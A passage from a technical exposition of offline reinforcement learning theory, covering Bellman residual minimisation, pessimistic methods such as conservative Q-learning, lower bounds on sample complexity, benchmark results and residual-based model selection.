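with the maximum at h = u. Let u be the residual at a state-action pair and let h be a function of that pair. The mean squared residual is then the maximum over h of the average of

2h(s, a) δ − h(s, a)²

Because δ appears only to the first power, one next state is again enough. Setting h = g − Q turns this expression into Antos and colleagues' loss term by term, so the two objectives are the same. Here h estimates the residual and g estimates the backup.

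Dai and colleagues (2018) combined this dual form with a smoothed maximum over actions in the SBEED algorithm. Xie and Jiang cite SBEED as evidence that the approach can perform well with deep networks. The critic still fails in the same two ways as before, because the dual form only describes it differently.

Feng and colleagues (2019) chose the test function h from the functions generated by a kernel K, a measure of similarity between state-action pairs. They dropped the −h² term and limited the size of h instead. The maximum then has a closed form, so there is no inner problem to solve. Writing x_i for the i-th recorded state and action, the loss is

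(1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j δ_i K(x_i, x_j) δ_j

This estimate resembles double sampling because each term multiplies the differences from two records, with a kernel that gives more weight to pairs of similar records. If i and j are different records drawn independently, the noise in δ_i and δ_j is independent, so the expected product has no variance term. Only the n terms with i = j contain squares. Leaving them out makes the estimate unbiased, and the bias from keeping them shrinks as the log grows.

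The kernel's width determines what the loss can detect. If the kernel is so narrow that no two records count as similar, only the terms with i = j remain and the learner minimises the naive loss. If it is so wide that all records count as identical, the loss is the square of the average difference, and large positive and negative residuals can cancel.

### Weighted averages instead of squares

Every bound on the greedy policy began with an average of signed residuals over the states and actions that a policy visits. Squares came in only because the learner did not know those visits. Xie and Jiang go back to the average. They choose the Q that minimises

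max over w in W of | average of w(s_i, a_i) δ_i |

where W is a class of weight functions. There is no square of δ, so there is no variance term. If w(s, a) is the ratio d^π(s, a)/μ(s, a) between a policy's visits and the data, the weighted average estimates the residual averaged over that policy's visits, which is the quantity in the bound.

It is enough that, for every greedy policy the value class can produce, some weighted sum of functions in W equals this ratio after rescaling. W need not contain the ratios themselves, because the loss is linear in w. With a table, W can be the set of functions that equal 1 at one state-action pair and 0 elsewhere. Minimising the loss then solves Bellman's equation in the process whose transition probabilities are the recorded frequencies.

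The split example shows what each weight contributes. Take first a single weight that is 1 on every record from A, B and C. Write a, b and c for their values. The differences, summed over an average episode, are

(b + c)/2 − a + (1 − b)/2 + (0 − c)/2 = 1/2 − a

The loss is zero whenever a = 1/2, whatever the values of B and C. This is the correct value for an episode starting from A, but it doesn't determine which action is better at D. To fix this, we can add weights for the two policies that start at D. For the policy that goes to C, the differences at D and C sum to (c − q) + (0 − c) = −q, where q is the value of "go", so the loss forces q to be 0. The weight for "stop" forces its value to be 0.2. The greedy policy is then correct even though c is still undetermined.

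Xie and Jiang prove that the output loses at most

2/(1 − γ) × ( value-class error + weight-class error + sampling error )

compared with the best policy the class can produce. The coverage coefficient multiplies only the sampling error, which shrinks as the log grows. In the bound for the critic method, it also multiplies the errors that come from an imperfect class. The difference matters when one candidate has a small residual everywhere and another has a small residual on the data but a large one where its own policy goes. The weighted average prefers the first, while the squared loss may not distinguish them.

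The sampling error is still large in practice. With γ = 0.99, C = 25, rewards between 0 and 1, and a value of 20 for the logarithm of the class sizes and confidence level, the bound guarantees a loss below 10 out of a possible 100 only after about 16 billion records.

A more basic difficulty is that the ratios depend on the unknown dynamics. A designer can guess, for example, that a value function varies smoothly with a machine's temperature, but has less basis for guessing how often an untried policy visits each state relative to the log. If the policy takes an action that is missing from the log, the ratio is undefined.

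### Orthogonality to test functions

Critics, kernels and weights all multiply δ by a function of the state and action and average the result. Zanette and Wainwright, in *Bellman Residual Orthogonalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a general principle. For a fixed policy π, they choose a set of test functions f and require the average of f × δ to be close to zero for each. In geometric terms, the residual has to be nearly orthogonal to every test function. They keep every Q that satisfies

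| average of f(s_i, a_i) δ_i | ≤ √(ρ/n) × √( average of f(s_i, a_i)² + λ )

Here ρ grows with the logarithm of the class sizes, and λ is about ρ/n. The smallest and largest predictions among the surviving functions give an interval for the policy's value.

The right-hand side keeps critics that single out individual records from making the learner fit noise. If n = 10,000, ρ = 10 and values are scaled to lie between −1 and 1, a test function that equals 1 on 1,000 records and 0 elsewhere limits the average of δ over those records to about 0.1. A test function that equals 1 on a single record limits δ there only to about 10, which no function in the class could exceed, so it has no effect. The learner therefore leaves Q unconstrained where there are too few data to separate noise from residual.

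Different choices of test functions recover the earlier methods. Using visit ratios gives a method close to Xie and Jiang's, while using functions that can represent the Bellman residuals corresponds to having a sufficiently rich critic class. Using differences between two candidate Q-functions extends least-squares temporal-difference learning to non-linear classes, and Zanette and Wainwright suggest this choice when nothing else is known about the problem.

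One set can also combine different kinds of test functions. If it includes both visit ratios and residual functions, the guarantee holds when either kind is right. Each new function adds a condition on Q but also raises ρ, which loosens all the conditions slightly.

### Training the smoothed version with gradient steps

Most of these guarantees assume that the learner solves the nested problem exactly. *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* analyses the output of stochastic gradient descent–ascent, which uses a small batch of records at each step to adjust Q to decrease the loss and the critic to increase it. The critic estimates only the expected next-state value, since the reward is known. The method also replaces the exact maximum with a smoothed one.

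After T steps on n independent records, the excess mean squared residual is at most of the order of 1/n + 1/T. Taking more than about n steps therefore does not improve the order of this bound. The table compares this bound with earlier results.

| Analysis | Function class | Main requirement | Excess squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maillard and colleagues | linear | simulator | 1/√n |
| Dai and colleagues | general | trajectory that quickly forgets its past | 1/√n |
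| Chen and Jiang | finite | realisability, complete critic class | 1/n |
| Duan and colleagues | general | complete critic class | 1/√n, or 1/n for finite and linear classes |
| *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* | general, including wide networks | conditions on the shape of the loss | 1/n |

These rates are for the squared residual, so the bound on lost reward shrinks only as their square root. At the 1/n rate, doubling the dataset cuts that bound by about 29 per cent.

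The numerical check used a process with 5 states, 3 actions and a discount factor of 0.9, small enough that every true quantity could be computed. Networks with 8, 16 and 32 units per layer were trained on 100 to 6,400 transitions, with 50 repetitions. On a logarithmic plot, the excess squared residual fell with a slope between −1.01 and −0.97, where −1 corresponds to a rate of 1/n for n transitions. Data from one continuous trajectory gave the same slopes. Network width changed the size of the error but not the rate at which it fell.

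The conditions on the loss include the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition for both Q and the critic, which existing proofs establish only for wide networks. The constants in these conditions must also stay controlled as the log grows, so the theorem does not cover a critic that grows with the log until it fits every record. As before, an inadequate critic class adds error to the guarantee. The analysis bounds only the residual, and a bound on the policy's reward still requires coverage.

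### Mixing one-step and two-step residuals

*Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations*, by Biswas, Li and Zhu, combines a test-function loss with a longer look ahead. It values a fixed policy using (1 − α) times the one-step residual plus α times the two-step residual. The largest value error is then at most

1 / ( (1 − γ)(1 + αγ) )

times the largest mixed residual. At γ = 0.9, this factor is 10 for α = 0, 6.9 for α = 0.5 and 5.3 for α = 1.

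Their critic is a weighted sum of features of the current state and of predicted features one and two steps later. Neural networks learn these predictions on one part of the log, and the learner then fits the values on the rest. The split keeps the critic's features from overfitting to noise in the records used to fit the values. As with the kernel loss, the best critic for each candidate value function has a closed form.

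The experiments covered two simulated processes and four robot-arm tasks at γ = 0.9, with 100 repetitions. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated values. The last column uses the best α, chosen with the true values, which a batch learner would not have.

| Problem | Fitted Q-evaluation | Kernel loss | Learned critic, one-step only | Learned critic, best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
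| Simulated, fully observed | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| Simulated, partly observed | 0.022 | 0.034 | 0.0185 | 0.0183 |
| Opening a door | 0.695 | 1.221 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Opening a drawer | 0.089 | 2.630 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Pressing a button | 0.0111 | 0.1392 | 0.0034 | 0.0032 |
| Opening a tap | 1.957 | 8.177 | 0.144 | 0.119 |

The learned critic accounts for most of the improvement. Even without mixing, it had lower error than fitted Q-evaluation on five of the six problems, with about one-eighth the error on the door task. Fitted Q-evaluation was clearly better on the fully observed simulated process, the simplest of the problems. The kernel loss, whose kernel was fixed in advance, did worse than fitted Q-evaluation on all six.

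Mixing itself added little. On the door task, moving α from 0 to 1 cut the squared bias from 0.046 to 0.038 but raised the variance from 0.038 to 0.046, so the total error was almost the same at both ends. At α = 0.5 it was about 2 per cent lower, which is well within the uncertainty of the estimates. Only the tap task showed a sizeable gain (17 per cent), and on two problems the best α was zero. Biswas, Li and Zhu also tried to choose α from the logged data alone, but none of their criteria consistently found the best value.

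## Actions the data do not cover, and pessimism

Fitted iteration and the corrected residual both deal with noise in the recorded transitions, but not with actions missing from the log. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that rewards lie between 0 and 5, so no value can exceed 50. State s0 has one action, which gives reward 0 and leads to state s. At s, action a gives reward 1, action b gives reward 0, and both end the episode. The log has many records of s0 and of action a, but none of b.

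| State, action | In the log | Q∗ | A learned Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0, its only action | yes | 0.9 | 45 |
| s, a | yes | 1 | 1 |
| s, b | no | 0 | 50 |

The learned function has zero residual on every record, because the best value at s is 50 and 0.9 × 50 = 45. Its greedy policy takes b and earns nothing. The transitions are deterministic, so a critic has no variance to remove and the corrected residual is also zero. Tabular fitted Q-iteration never changes the value of b, so the outcome depends on the starting function. If b starts at 50, the method returns the function in the table after one round. If b starts at zero, the method finds the correct policy, but only by luck. If the rewards were −1 for a and −10 for b, the same starting value would make b look better than a.

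### Why the maximum selects overestimates

When a learner evaluates a fixed policy, a state-action pair missing from the data can make the estimate too high or too low. When the learner takes a maximum over actions, the harm comes mainly from overestimates. If it had set Q(s, b) to −50 in the example, the greedy policy would have taken a, and the value of s0 would have been correct. Underestimating an unrecorded action does no harm unless that action is the best one, but overestimating it can change both the policy and the value of every state that leads to it.

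When many actions have few records each, a learner will almost certainly overestimate at least one of them. Suppose there is one state, and every action pays either 1 or 0. The log has 1,000 records of one action, which paid 1 in 70 per cent of them, and two records of each of 50 other actions, which pay 1 with probability 30 per cent. The chance that at least one of the 50 paid 1 both times is 99 per cent. A learner that picks the action with the highest average will then choose an action whose estimated average payoff is 1 but whose true average payoff is 0.3.

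Such errors compound over many steps. Suppose a state always returns to itself with zero reward, the log contains only action a, and the function class always gives an unrecorded action b a value one higher than a. Bellman's equation on the records is then Q(a) = γ(Q(a) + 1), which gives Q(a) = 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. The true value is 0, so at γ = 0.99 an error of 1 in how the function generalises causes an error of 99 at a recorded pair.

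A learner that can act in the environment corrects these mistakes because it tries the overvalued action and sees what happens. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) make this comparison in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* and point out that the problem in training comes from actions missing from the data, not from missing states. Backups use Q only at recorded next states, but for any action the current policy might take there.

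The earlier guarantees avoid this problem by assuming that the data cover every policy the learner could output. This assumption, called all-policy coverage, fails here because the policy that takes b has an infinite concentrability coefficient. Logs from a hospital or a factory rarely satisfy it, because people there avoid most actions on purpose.

### Using the residual as a constraint

In the problem with 51 actions, the remedy is to compare each action's lowest plausible mean reward instead of its observed average. A standard bound for averages gives intervals that contain all 51 true means at once with 95 per cent confidence. The lower end is 0.64 for the familiar action and −0.32 or less for each of the others, so the learner chooses the familiar one. Jiang and Xie show that if every interval is valid, the chosen action's true mean is at least the lower end of its interval, which is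 at least as high as the lower end for the best action. The learner therefore loses at most the distance between the best action's true mean and the lower end of its interval, however uncertain the other actions are.

To apply the same idea to a policy that acts over many steps, the learner needs a lower limit on the policy's value. The telescoping bound supplies one, but its width depends on the policy's concentrability coefficient, which the learner cannot compute without knowing the dynamics. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found a way round this. They use the residual as a constraint instead of an objective:

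1. For each policy π, compute the corrected residual of every function f in the class, using T^π, and keep the functions for which it is at most a threshold ε. The functions that remain are the version space of π.
2. Value π by the lowest prediction J_f(π) that any function in its version space makes. Call this L(π).
3. Output the policy with the highest L(π).

In the example, every function in the version space of "take a" has Q(s, a) = 1 and Q(s0) = 0.9, so L is 0.9. For "take b", Q(s, b) can be anything from 0 to 50 and still fit the data. The lowest value gives L = 0, so the learner takes a. The function that caused the failure is still in the version space of "take b", but it no longer affects the learner's choice.

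The derivation of the guarantee is short. Let π̂ be the output and π_c any policy one would like to match. Suppose ε is large enough that the version space of every policy π contains Q^π itself. Then L(π) never exceeds J(π), and because π̂ has the highest L,

J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π_c) − L(π̂) ≤ J(π_c) − L(π_c)

The last expression involves only π_c. If f is the function that attains L(π_c), the telescoping identity and the change from the policy's visits to the data give

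J(π_c) − L(π_c) = avg(π_c, T^π_c f − f) / (1 − γ) ≤ √C(π_c) / (1 − γ) × ‖T^π_c f − f‖_μ

Since f passed the test, its true mean squared residual is at most about 2ε, so

J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≤ √(2 ε C(π_c)) / (1 − γ)

Pessimism removes the C(π_f) term from the earlier bound because L(π̂) cannot exceed the true value of π̂. The data then need to cover only π_c, a condition called single-policy coverage.

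The threshold must be of order V² ln(|F||Π|/δ)/n, where V is the largest possible value, |F| and |Π| are the numbers of functions and policies, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and n is the number of records. The loss therefore shrinks as 1/√n, but the factors multiplying it are large. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, a coefficient of 25 and a logarithm of 20, the bound on the loss falls below 10 out of a possible 100 only after 500 million records, even with its numerical constants left out.

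The comparison policy π_c need not be optimal. If the data cover the best policy badly and a decent one well, the learner is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the decent one. The policy that produced the log has a coefficient of 1, so the learned policy cannot be much worse than it, provided that the policy class contains it. For policies that leave the data only occasionally, Xie and colleagues add a term to the bound for the uncovered share of the visits. This term is small if the functions in the version space agree on those visits.

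### What the guarantee assumes

The function class must contain Q^π for every candidate policy, or L(π) may not be a valid lower limit. The corrected residual is also unreliable unless the class satisfies completeness for T^π. Xie and colleagues assume completeness for all policies, but Jiang and Xie show that completeness for π_c alone is enough. If it fails for another policy π, L(π) may be lower than necessary, but the true Q^π still passes the test.

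The method also requires choosing ε. If ε is too small, the test can reject the true function, which makes the lower limits invalid, while too large a value makes the learner more cautious than the data warrant. The theoretical value depends on how closely the class can represent the true functions, which is unknown in practice.

Computation is also an obstacle, because the learner must search over policies, find the worst function for each one, and fit a critic to test each function. With two actions and only 100 states, there are about 10^30 deterministic policies.

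### A version that a computer can run

Xie and colleagues therefore also propose pessimistic soft policy iteration, which builds up a policy gradually instead of searching through all of them:

1. Start with a policy π_1 that takes every action with equal probability.
2. In round t, find the function f_t that minimises J_f(π_t) + λ × (corrected residual of f for π_t).
3. Multiply the probability of each action in each state by exp(η f_t(s, a)), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. This gives π_{t+1}.
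4. After T rounds, choose one of the T policies at random at the start of each episode and follow it throughout.

The penalty weight λ replaces the threshold ε, and η is a step size. In the example, when λ is large, f_t assigns a value close to 1 to action a and 0 to action b in every round. With η = 0.1, the policy chooses action a 99.3 per cent of the time after 50 rounds.

The proof relies on the policy changing in small steps. Ideally π_t would be greedy for f_t, but f_t is the worst function for π_t, so the learner must choose π_t before it knows f_t. The multiplicative update comes from online learning, the theory of repeated decisions against an unpredictable opponent. It ensures that, averaged over the rounds, the chosen actions score almost as well under f_1, …, f_T as those of any fixed policy.

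With linear features, the second step is a convex quadratic problem. The algorithm is tractable, but its loss bound shrinks more slowly than that of the exhaustive search, as n^(−1/3) for linear classes and n^(−1/5) in general. Halving the bound therefore takes 8 or 32 times as many records, respectively, compared with 4 times for the exhaustive search. The proof also requires completeness for every policy the algorithm might produce.

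Jiang and Xie note that with neural networks, the second step becomes a nested minimisation and maximisation that is difficult to tune, and that the learner has to store every past f_t to compute the current policy. Practical implementations replace the nested problem with the usual frozen-target updates, which break the guarantee. A frozen target fixes the values of later states before the learner fits the earlier ones, so pessimism about the starting state has little influence on the later values.

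Another option is to make fitted Q-iteration itself pessimistic, by subtracting a penalty from each regression before using it in the next round:

Q_k(s, a) = (fitted value at s, a) − b_k(s, a)

Pessimistic value iteration subtracts from each fitted value a penalty b_k, which is large where the data are thin. It needs only ordinary regressions, but it also needs a valid error estimate at every state-action pair, which is available for linear regression but hard to get from a neural network. The function class must also contain the Bellman backup of every possible function, because a fitted value minus a penalty may lie outside the class. For linear classes with few actions, the method of Xie and colleagues needs fewer records by a factor of about d, the number of features, because it is pessimistic only about a policy's total value and not about every pair.

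### Why coverage and realisability are not enough

Pessimistic methods need less coverage from the data, but they still need completeness. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved that coverage and realisability alone are not enough. Their proof uses processes whose start state has two actions. One action leads to a state that gives a reward of about 3/8 on every later step. The other leads to a random state from a hidden subset of a large set of intermediate states. Each state in the subset then leads permanently to X, which gives a reward of 1 per step, or to Y, which gives none. The intermediate states outside the subset, which no policy can reach, lead to Z or Y.

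The log covers all intermediate states evenly, including the unreachable ones, but has no records from Z. The learner has to find out which of two kinds of process it faces.

| | First kind | Second kind |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that a policy can reach | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a reachable state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unreachable state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
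| Reward at Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Share of recorded transitions into X, Y and Z | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |
| Average reward per step after the second action | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The second action is wrong in the first kind of process and right in the second, but the recorded frequencies are the same in both. An algorithm can tell the two kinds of process apart only from repeated records of the same intermediate state. Any algorithm with fewer than about S^(1/3) records, where S is the number of states, therefore loses a constant fraction of the largest possible value in at least one of the processes. For 10^18 states, this threshold is about a million records, and S can be arbitrarily large.

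All the assumptions except completeness hold here. The concentrability coefficient is at most 16 for every policy, and the function class has two members and contains the Q-function of every policy. Completeness fails because, in the first kind of process, the backup of the wrong candidate is proportional to 1/4 at reachable states and 3/4 at unreachable ones. The average is 1/2, which is what that candidate predicts for all of them.

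Foster and colleagues have a second theorem for logs that actual policies produced, which cannot contain unreachable states but can contain states that are rare at the moment when they matter. The number of records must then grow either with a power of S or exponentially with the coefficient or the horizon. Both results depend on random transitions, because minimising the Bellman residual succeeds with coverage and realisability alone when the dynamics are deterministic.

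Completeness does not make every form of pessimism work either. Many practical methods use candidates for Q∗ instead of the value functions of particular policies. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, prove that such methods can need arbitrarily many records even when the class contains Q∗, completeness holds and the data cover the optimal policy.

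In their example, one of the actions u and v gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and the other with probability 1/2 + Δ, but the learner does not know which is which. Each action leads through one of many intermediate states. The better action then leads to a state where the recorded action z gives a reward of 1. The worse one leads to a state where z gives 0, one unrecorded action gives 1 and another gives −2. The optimal value of both final states is 1, so Q∗ is the same at every intermediate state and does not show where each one leads. The learner can safely take only z, so it has to find out which of u and v is better, which takes about 1/Δ² records. With fewer records it has to guess, and loses about 1/2 on average. If Δ = 0.001, the learner needs about a million records to avoid this loss, although the expected immediate rewards differ by only 0.001.

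The guarantee of Xie and colleagues still holds because it requires more of the function class. The class would have to contain the value function of the policy "always take z", which differs between the two groups of intermediate states. Since the grouping is unknown, the class would need a candidate for every possible grouping, and the logarithm of its size would grow with the number of states.

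Liu and colleagues also show that it matters whether a pessimistic method first maximises over actions or first minimises over candidate value functions. Suppose that one state has actions x and y, and the data are consistent with two candidates, which give the actions values (1, 0) and (0.49, 0.51). Methods based on Q∗ often pick the candidate whose best value is lowest, here the second, and act greedily on it. They take y and lose 1 if the first candidate is true. A learner that values each action by its worst case gives x 0.49 and y 0, so it takes x and loses at most 0.02.

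Extra conditions make the Q∗ approach workable, such as a clear gap in value between the best action and the others in every state, or a penalty on departures from a reference policy. With such a penalty, Liu and colleagues reduce the number of records needed for a loss of ε from order 1/ε⁴ to order 1/ε², but they count the penalty as part of the loss.

### Staying close to the recorded actions

Practical methods mostly give up the version space and discourage unrecorded actions directly. The simplest rule changes the target of fitted Q-iteration, so that the maximum runs only over actions that the old policy π_D would plausibly take:

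y = r + γ max { Q(s', b) : π_D(b | s') is not too small }

In the example, b is excluded and the value of s0 becomes 0.9. When states seldom repeat, the log contains only one action for each next state, so the learner must estimate π_D with a model. Kumar and colleagues point out that this is hard when the log mixes data from several sources.

Softer versions let the policy depart from the data at a price. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far one distribution is from another, the policy maximises the average over recorded states of

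Σ_a π(a | s) Q(s, a) − α Σ_a π(a | s) ln( π(a | s) / π_D(a | s) )

The solution π(a | s) is proportional to π_D(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/α). An action that π_D never takes has probability zero under π, whatever its Q-value, and a larger α keeps π closer to π_D.

Jiang and Xie consider this a weak safeguard. Taking an action ten times as often as the old policy did adds only about 2.3 to the logarithm, but a policy that does this at each of 20 steps follows trajectories that are 10^20 times rarer in the data than under the new policy. The penalty also restricts actions in each state separately, whereas the theory needs coverage only of the states and actions that the policy visits.

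### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), by Kumar and colleagues, leaves the policy free and changes the value function. In each round it minimises

α × average of [ ln Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)) − Q(s, a_i) ] + ½ × average of (Q(s, a_i) − y_i)²

where a_i is the recorded action and y_i the frozen target. The logarithm is a smoothed maximum over all actions, so the bracket measures how far the highest value at s exceeds the value of the recorded action. For the learned function in the example it is 49 at state s. It falls as Q(s, b) falls, and at Q(s, b) = −5 it is only 0.002. The value of a stays near 1 throughout, and that of s0 drops to 0.9.

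For a closely related objective, Kumar and colleagues prove that the learned value of a policy is at most its true value if α is large enough. The theorem assumes that values are stored in a table and that every action has positive probability in the data at every recorded state, so it does not cover actions missing from the data. Their appendix extends the result to linear functions and neural networks. Liu and colleagues later gave the first bound on how much data CQL needs with general function classes.

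Their 2020 experiments used D4RL, a collection of logs from simulated robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. The comparison included plain imitation of the log, three methods that keep the policy close to the data, and SAC, a standard algorithm with no protection against unseen actions.

| Log | SAC | Imitation | Best of three constrained methods | CQL |
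|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | −1.9 | 107.0 | 108.2 | 104.8 |
| Hopper, expert | 0.7 | 109.0 | 110.3 | 109.9 |
| Hopper, random and expert mixed | 5.6 | 10.1 | 11.1 | 110.5 |
| Walker, mediocre policy | 0.9 | 6.6 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| Ant in a medium maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| Robot hand with a pen, cloned demonstrations | 23.5 | 56.9 | 26.5 | 39.2 |

SAC scored about zero on logs from experts, where copying the data was enough to match the experts. CQL had a large advantage on logs that mixed good and bad behaviour, but on logs from a single policy it was roughly level with the constrained methods. On the pen task, imitation beat all of these methods.

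### Too much caution

A pessimistic learner avoids regions the data cover poorly, though *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that their true value might be high. If b in the example really gave a reward of 5, the learner would still take a and give up 3.6 in value at s0. No method can avoid this loss without new data, but a badly scaled penalty can also waste existing data.

Kumar and colleagues show that, in a table, the closely related objective amounts to maximising the return estimated from the log minus α/(1 − γ) times a penalty, which is the average over the policy's visits of

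Σ_a π(a | s) ( π(a | s) / π_D(a | s) − 1 )

Suppose there is a single decision with no later steps. The old policy took action a, which has a reward of 1, in 90 per cent of cases, and action b, which has a reward of 1.5, in the rest. The best policy under this objective takes b with probability 0.1 + 0.0225/α, up to a maximum of 1. At α = 1 that is 12 per cent, so the learned policy stays close to the old one, however many records of b the log contains. It takes b every time only if α is 0.025 or less. The penalty depends on an action's share of the log, not on the number of times it occurs. Kumar and colleagues note that the α needed for a valid lower bound shrinks as the data grow, so a value that suits a small log is too cautious for a large one.

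*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a matching pattern on two robots, where CQL performed worse as the share of random records in a mix of random and expert records rose. A larger random share may also leave fewer expert records to learn from, so CQL's pessimism may not explain the whole decline.

How evenly pessimism is applied may matter more than how strong it is. In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) trained networks on deliberately lowered values for a two-joint arm, with the shoulder at four positions a quarter-turn apart, and tested them at other positions around the circle. When they lowered the values in the same way at all four positions, performance at the new positions stayed close to optimal, even with reductions ten times the largest possible return. When the reductions differed between positions,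 performance fell as they grew. The experiment tested how a policy that is already optimal in training transfers to new situations, so it does not show that heavy pessimism is harmless in general. But a real log covers some situations better than others, so the penalties it induces also differ between situations.

### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls D4RL the standard suite for continuous control, but *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) describes D4RL's tasks as saturated since 2024. Researchers have been moving to OGBench, a harder collection of navigation and manipulation tasks. CQL has become a historical baseline. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares against it on D4RL but not on OGBench.

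Methods that keep the policy close to the data have stayed competitive for longer. *Flow Q-Learning* (2025) reports that one of them, ReBRAC, achieves the best results on many D4RL tasks, and *floq* (2025) describes it as the strongest method with a conventional Q-network and a Gaussian policy. Newer methods mainly change the form of the policy. A flow policy turns random noise into an action through a learned transformation, so it can imitate data containing several distinct ways of doing a task. Flow Q-learning combines such a policy with the same kind of constraint as ReBRAC.

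On six OGBench tasks, *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports average scores out of 100 of 68 for its own flow method, 63 for SORL and 47 for flow Q-learning. *Guided Flow Policy* (2025) reports the best or nearly the best result on all 144 tasks tested, after about 15,000 training runs. These comparisons come from the inventors of the winning methods, and according to the survey of flow matching, the lack of a common benchmark makes direct comparison difficult.

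How researchers set the strength of the constraint is a bigger concern for anyone who has only logged data. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that earlier work often tuned such settings by running candidate policies in the simulator, without documenting how much. Their evaluation protocol counts those runs. A hospital or factory that cannot try out policies has to choose α, λ or ε from the recorded data alone.

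## Using residuals to choose between learned value functions

All these methods require the user to choose settings, such as the function class, the number of rounds and the degree of pessimism. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Paine, Paduraru and colleagues trained 256 policies on each of ten simulated control tasks and found that the quality of the policies depended heavily on these choices. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) reports that most papers on offline learning avoid the choice by giving results for the best settings. To choose settings, a batch learner needs a score that it can compute from the log.

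### Why the held-out residual is not a validation loss

Jiang and Xie explain that held-out error is a reliable score in supervised learning because a fixed model's average error on n held-out examples is within about 1/√n of its true error. The obvious counterpart in batch reinforcement learning is to train candidate Q-functions on most of the log and compare their naive empirical residuals on the rest.

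Holding out records exposes a function that has memorised its training data, but it does not remove the variance term. Because that term differs between candidates, a low score may only mean that a candidate's next-state values vary little.

Suppose the workshop's candidates are Q∗ and the minimiser of the naive loss, whose policy never repairs a worn machine. Their expected scores are 1.49 and 0.86, so the wrong function wins on average. With equal weights on the four state-action pairs, a good machine wears out in 5 per cent of records, and these records count heavily against Q∗. A held-out set of 20 records has a 36 per cent chance of containing none of them, in which case Q∗ wins. With 1,000 records, Q∗ almost never wins, so more validation data makes the wrong choice more likely.

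The regression loss of fitted Q-iteration cannot replace this score, because two separate runs have different frozen targets, so their losses are not comparable.

Even the exact residual would be an imperfect score for policies. Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*, point out that applying any increasing function to Q∗ leaves the greedy policy optimal but generally makes the residual non-zero. In the workshop example, doubling Q∗ produces residuals as large as the rewards, up to 5, whereas the original crude guess had no residual above 3.

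### Studies that ranked policies by temporal-difference error

The temporal-difference error is the difference between the two sides of Bellman's equation on one record. Several studies trained many policies, measured each one's true return in a simulator or on a robot, and checked whether this error predicted how the policies ranked by return. The rank correlation they used is 1 if two rankings agree exactly and −1 if one reverses the other. A low error should go with a high return, so a perfect predictor would have a correlation of −1.

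Irpan and colleagues measured the correlation between a Q-function's Bellman residual and the performance of its policy. It was −0.15 for 1,000 random Q-functions in a small decision tree, −0.18 for 175 networks that played the video game Pong, and −0.51 for simulated robot arms grasping unfamiliar objects. For 15 policies on a real robot arm, with success rates from 17 to 91 per cent, it was +0.48, so policies with larger residuals tended to grasp better. The decision tree is a weak test because random functions nearly all have large residuals, and the bounds on policy performance then guarantee nothing.

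They proposed a different score for tasks that end in success or failure. It is the average Q-value of actions in successful episodes minus the average Q-value of all actions. Its rank correlation with true success on the real arm was 0.94, but it does not apply to tasks with graded rewards.

Paine and colleagues also found that temporal-difference error ranked policies poorly, and suggested that it reflects the Q-function's quality more than the policy's. But the formula they give averages the signed errors without squaring them, so positive and negative errors cancel. Their result is therefore weak evidence against the squared residual.

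The test by Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, is harder to dismiss. They simulated the treatment of patients with sepsis, with eight combinations of treatments and a final reward of +1 for survival or −1 for death. They generated 10,000 training episodes and 10,000 validation episodes by choosing treatments at random, so the data covered the actions well. They trained 96 networks by fitted Q-iteration with different settings, and repeated the experiment ten times. Ranking the networks by temporal-difference error gave a correlation below 0.3 with the ranking by true policy value, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.89 for fitted Q-evaluation.

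Apart from the random transitions, the sparse rewards may explain part of this failure. Some of the networks had trained for only one round, so they had learned to predict only the immediate reward. These networks predicted about zero until the last step, so their error was close to zero on most records even though they had learned almost nothing about treatment.

### Estimating the residual with a separate regression

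To estimate the residual more accurately, Zitovsky and colleagues propose a method called supervised Bellman validation, which has four steps:

1. Put 80 per cent of the recorded trajectories in a training set and the rest in a validation set.
2. Train the candidates Q_1, …, Q_M on the training set.
3. For each candidate, fit a separate regression to its targets r + γ max_b Q_m(s', b), also on the training set.
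4. Score the candidate by the average squared difference between Q_m and its fitted regression on the validation set.

The regression estimates T∗Q_m, so it serves as the critic in the corrected residual. Because Q_m is now fixed, there is no nested problem to solve. *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) objects that someone must still choose the function class for this regression, which is another selection problem. This problem is easier because the targets are fixed and the regression's held-out error is a proper validation loss. That error identifies the best available regression, but it does not show how close that regression is to the true backup.

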